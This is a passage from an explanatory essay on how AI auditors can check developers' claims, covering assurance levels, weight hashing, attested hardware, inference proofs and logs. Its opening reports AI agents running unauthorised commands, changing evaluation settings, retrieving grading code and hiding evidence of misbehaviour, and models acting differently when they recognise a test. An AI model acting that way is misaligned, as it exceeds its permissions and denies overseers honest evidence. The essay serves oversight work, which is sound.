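AI evidence is also harder to trust than a bank letter because an AI agent, unlike cash, may be able to alter the evidence about itself. In July 2026, by OpenAI's account, several of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as they would any security-critical system.

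A model can also distort a test without altering any records, if it recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. In its 2025 review of Claude Opus 4, METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. Anthropic had relied partly on the model's written reasoning, but a model might learn to recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning. METR was less worried about Opus 4 because its abilities were very limited, but that reassurance weakens as models improve.

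In such a case the developer may be as mistaken as the assessor, just as Peregrine's accounting staff may have been mistaken about the bank's address. The developer could hand over all its test results unaltered and still give the assessor a false picture of the model.

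## What could an AI auditor do in place of writing to the bank?

An AI auditor has no bank to write to, but it can check some of a developer's claims without taking the developer's word. The most advanced methods check only whether customers are using the same model that the auditor tested. A chip maker's signature, a mathematical proof or a sample taken from the public service can each help to show this. It is much harder to establish that the developer has disclosed every model, test and incident.

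### Four levels of assurance

The less an auditor trusts the developer, the more it has to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). At the lowest, the auditor takes most of the developer's statements at face value, and at the highest, it assumes the developer may be trying to deceive it. The cost figures are the paper's own loose estimates.

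| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of a model, written statements, interviews with key staff | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
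| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus signed evidence from the hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new evasion methods, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

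In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year with some investment. They described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 could be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious spending began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

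An AAL-2 auditor can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. Wirecard deceived its auditors, so a similar fraud could pass an audit at either of the levels the paper treats as within reach.

AAL-4 is meant to withstand deception because a developer would have to defeat many separate checks at once. Several audit teams work without relying on each other's tools or sources. Inspectors arrive unannounced and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Staff can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing, and another team attacks the verification system to find its weaknesses.

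One of the paper's recommendations, which needs no new technology, is that the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already require.

### A fingerprint of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. The auditor hashes the weights it tests and records the result. Anyone who later hashes the weights on a customer-facing server can compare the two strings to check whether the weights are the same. The developer can also publish the hash to commit to a particular model without revealing the weights, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains.

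Hashing a model takes almost no effort. If Meta had published a hash of the Llama 4 version it entered on LMArena, anyone who downloaded the released model could have hashed it and seen that the two were different.

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show which model a server is running, just as an account number identifies an account but doesn't show its balance. If the developer computes the hash and sends it to the auditor, the auditor has only another figure from the developer.

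Hashes also change for innocent reasons. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but changes its hash. The auditor then needs evidence that the compressed file came from the original. A model with identical weights can also behave differently if the developer changes its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". The auditor can hash these settings too, but some change too often for an old hash to be very useful.

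### Tests inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Through a process called remote attestation, the chip can also sign a statement about which software is running there, and an outsider can check the signature.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a way to test a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions:

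1. The protected environment starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the software with the published version.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts its test code and questions. Only the protected environment can decrypt them.
4. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result.
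5. The chip signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

The same design can cover the service that customers use. A second protected environment reads the log and loads weights only if their hash matches the one recorded there. Each reply can then carry a signed statement linking it to the tested model. The design also handles compression, because the protected environment can compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions.

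Attestation shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, and it stops the developer from seeing the questions in advance or quietly replacing a bad score. It doesn't show that the test was good or that the developer has no other models.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive because it ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, which was 2.2 times the cost on the same kind of processor without protection. At the paper's prices, it was also about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the unprotected processor with the GPU.

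Protected GPUs avoid most of this slowdown. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues ran a small model on an Nvidia H100 with and without protection. Protection reduced the number of tokens per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

Large models need many GPUs, but the H100 did not encrypt the direct links between GPUs or the GPU's own memory, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). AI companies still have little experience using protected GPUs for audits. Brundage and colleagues mention one trial, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which covered only small systems that were not in production.

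An auditor must still get the chip maker's reference values directly from the chip maker. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a checker reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's report, then requests the correct reference values from Nvidia's own service. This is equivalent to finding the bank's address independently. If the developer supplied both the report and the reference values, a match would be no better evidence than the match between Wirecard's books and the trustee's letters.

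### Proofs that a model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof can replace the chip maker's signature. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights. When the model answers a question, the developer computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to that question, produce that answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and an answer that those weights did not produce has only a negligible chance of passing. In a "zero-knowledge" version, the proof also reveals nothing about the weights.

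*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that a developer's signature on each answer would not serve the same purpose, because it is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Citadelle's letters had the same weakness. A proof doesn't depend on the honesty of the developer or anyone else.

Until recently such proofs were too slow to use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic presented a much faster system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic has made it open source, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as normal running. That month Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, also published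 a system for models whose weights are public:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights |
| Speed | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in batches | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents |
| Longest text measured | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default; optionally every token, by a looser test | The whole reply |
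| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 18.8 MB | About 135 MB for 4,096 tokens |

Sable's proofs leak a little about the weights each time, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would give a secret model away.

Both systems also require a change to the model. Ordinary AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and how many requests they handle at once, but a proof needs arithmetic with exactly one right answer. The developer therefore has to convert the model to whole numbers and serve that version to customers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. An auditor would have to test the converted model because that is the version the proofs cover.

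Developers don't have to prove every reply. An outsider could pick one in 10,000 at random, after the developer has sent it, and demand a proof. Even if a proof takes 95 times as much computing as a reply, this adds less than 1% to the computing bill. If the developer had secretly used another model for 5% of replies, the chance that 60 checked replies would include at least one of those is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

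Another way to save money is to check only part of the calculation behind each reply. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a few for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-weight model by an older method. But partial checks can miss a provider that cheats on only some of the calculation. Song's system also checks samples, and at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch wholesale substitution, which is the more obvious way for a provider to save money.

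### Testing for a swapped model from outside

An auditor can also query the public service and compare its answers with those of the model it tested. The auditor needs no special hardware, and only a reference copy of the model from the developer. Cai and colleagues tried the main methods and found that most fail against a developer that cheats carefully.

Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program trained to recognise writing style could tell models from different families apart about 98% of the time. When they tested such programs on a model and its own compressed version, the programs were right about half the time, no better than chance. Scores on standard tests barely differ between the two versions. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed version scored 77.8%. Asking a model for its name doesn't work if the provider has instructed it to give a different one.

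A better method is to collect many answers to the same prompts from both models and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. This had some success with large models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

The strongest signal was the probability the model gave each token it produced, which reveals even small changes to the weights. But many services don't disclose these probabilities, which also vary slightly between machines running the same model.

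Newer tests may do better when a provider diverts only some of its traffic to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a low-cost test on 16 models and also tries to estimate the share of traffic diverted. But if the provider recognises the auditor, it can send the auditor's queries to the right model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. No statistical method can detect this, because every answer the auditor receives will be genuine.

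### Logs, supplier records and staff

A developer can make its logs very hard to rewrite without detection by including in each new entry a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry changes every hash that follows. At the end of each day, the developer sends the latest hash to an outsider to keep. If someone later edits or deletes an entry from before that point, the hash recomputed from the log will no longer match the outsider's copy. The outsider never has to see the log itself, so the arrangement is inexpensive and keeps the log's contents secret.

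KPMG received the minutes of Wirecard's 2016 and 2017 meetings late. If Wirecard had lodged a hash of each set of minutes at the time, KPMG could at least have established when they were written. But a chained log preserves false entries just as well as true ones, and it can't supply what nobody recorded. Citadelle's letters were false from the day they were written, so a log would not have corrected them.

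Cloud companies and chip suppliers have records that the developer doesn't control. Brundage and colleagues recommend "compute accounting", which means tracking all of a company's computing power to see whether its declared activities explain how it was used. Suppose a cloud company's invoices show 10,000 chips rented for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the developer's logs account for 6.9 million, the other 300,000 need an explanation. Some chips will have been idle or broken, but 4% of a large company's computing could also have gone to many small, undeclared training runs. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors to take the developer's figures on trust in lower-level audits.

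To hear from employees, an auditor needs a contact channel that managers can't monitor and the freedom to choose whom it interviews. Suppose that hiding a training run takes 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a bounty doubled each person's chance to 10%, that would rise to 88%. Real colleagues influence each other, so the true numbers would probably be lower. A tip also helps only if the auditor follows it through to a conclusion. EY knew of a whistleblower's allegations when it signed Wirecard's 2016 accounts.

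### Is the tested model the one that customers use?

Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and wants to know in June whether customers are still getting the same model. Suppose also that the developer rents its servers from a cloud company.

The auditor starts with the fingerprint it took in March. If the developer ran one model during the tests and gave the auditor a different file to hash, the fingerprint is of the wrong model, and every later comparison will confirm that model instead of the one tested. The auditor can prevent this by testing inside protected hardware, so that the chip hashes the same weights it runs in the tests.

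In June the auditor asks the production servers for attestations. Each request includes a new random number, which the chip must sign along with the hash, so the developer can't reuse an old attestation. The auditor checks the signatures using details from the chip maker. These checks can all work and still mislead the auditor, because the developer may have directed it to a few servers set aside for the audit. KPMG had a similar problem in Manila, where it visited real bank branches but met people it had no independent reason to trust.

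The auditor therefore needs to reach the service as a customer does, by opening ordinary accounts under names the developer can't link to the auditor and sending the kind of questions customers send. If the service provides an attestation with every connection, and ties it to the key that encrypts the conversation, the auditor knows that its question went to the server that signed the attestation. As with the proofs, 60 such connections would have a 95% chance of exposing a developer that diverts 5% of its traffic at random. Without attestation, the auditor has to rely on statistical tests, which may fail to detect 20% substitution.

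If the developer recognises the auditor's accounts, a larger sample won't help. Letting every customer check, as Schnabl and colleagues' design allows, would be safer because the developer could not tell in advance which customers would do so.

The auditor then turns to the cloud company's records. If they show 1,000 servers and the developer has produced attestations from only 600, the other 400 may be doing research or serving customers with another model, and the developer has to account for them. But the cloud company depends on the developer's business and may have invested in the developer. Citadelle's director lied to keep a business relationship, and a cloud company could leave servers out of its records for the same reason. The auditor could compare the records with chip deliveries or electricity use, or visit the data centre unannounced.

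These checks are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four would miss a swap 20% of the time. If their failures were independent, all four would miss it 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the developer knows which accounts, servers and supplier contacts the auditor is using, and can prepare all of them. The chance of missing the swap is then at least 10%, and a fifth check of the same kind would hardly change it.

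### Objections

Developers have good reason to protect their secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research stolen, and whoever steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. Protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs largely address this concern, because the auditor never has to hold the weights. Auditors can read documents on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors, as buyers' advisers sometimes do before a merger.

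However, secrecy also limits what the auditor can notice. In the Attestable Audits design, the environment releases only one overall result. Someone who reads a model's individual answers may see that it behaves oddly or seems to recognise the test, and a single score would hide that. Sealed tests are therefore good for confirming a result but poor for finding unexpected problems.

Computing overhead is becoming a weaker objection to these tools. Protected GPUs add only a few percent on a busy service, at least for a small model, and random sampling makes even computationally heavy proofs practical. Developers may also want the tools for themselves. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods, and it would help developers detect tampering by their own staff. The largest expense in an audit will probably be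 people, since AAL-3 and AAL-4 need teams of specialists for years.

Hardware flaws are more serious. With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting the properties of large models, relies on Intel's and Nvidia's hardware working as designed. Researchers have repeatedly broken hardware protections of this kind. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites several attacks, including one that taps the connection between a processor and its memory. That attack requires physical access, which the operator of a data centre has. Song adds that today's attestation for AI requires particular GPUs and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so some developers could not use it for all of their models.

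An auditor could run the same test on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to break all of it. Schnabl and colleagues point out that a thief would then need to break only one maker's hardware to steal the weights. An auditor who worries most about false results should therefore use several makers, though a developer who worries most about theft will prefer one.

The newest objection concerns the cryptography itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

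Attestation depends on digital signatures. If the weaknesses affect the type of signature a chip uses, someone who knows about them might be able to forge the chip's attestations, much as Parmalat forged a bank's letter. Hashes are probably safer, because one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes is built entirely from standard hash functions, and a serious flaw in those functions would presumably have affected it. FlashProve and Sable also rely mainly on hash functions, but different ones, and outsiders can't yet be sure about any of them.

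The announcement also puts auditors at a disadvantage, because two of the companies they would be auditing know which algorithms are weak and the auditors don't. There is no sign that either company would use this knowledge to forge evidence, and both reported their findings to the US government. But an auditor shouldn't have to rely on a signature that the audited company may know how to forge. Moving attestation to the new standards would deal with this particular problem, although chips with older signatures built in may be hard to update.

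Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in production was affected. Auditors should therefore expect to replace algorithms from time to time, and should keep some evidence that doesn't depend on signatures at all. For example, if an outsider recorded the hash of a log in March, forging a signature in June wouldn't change that record.
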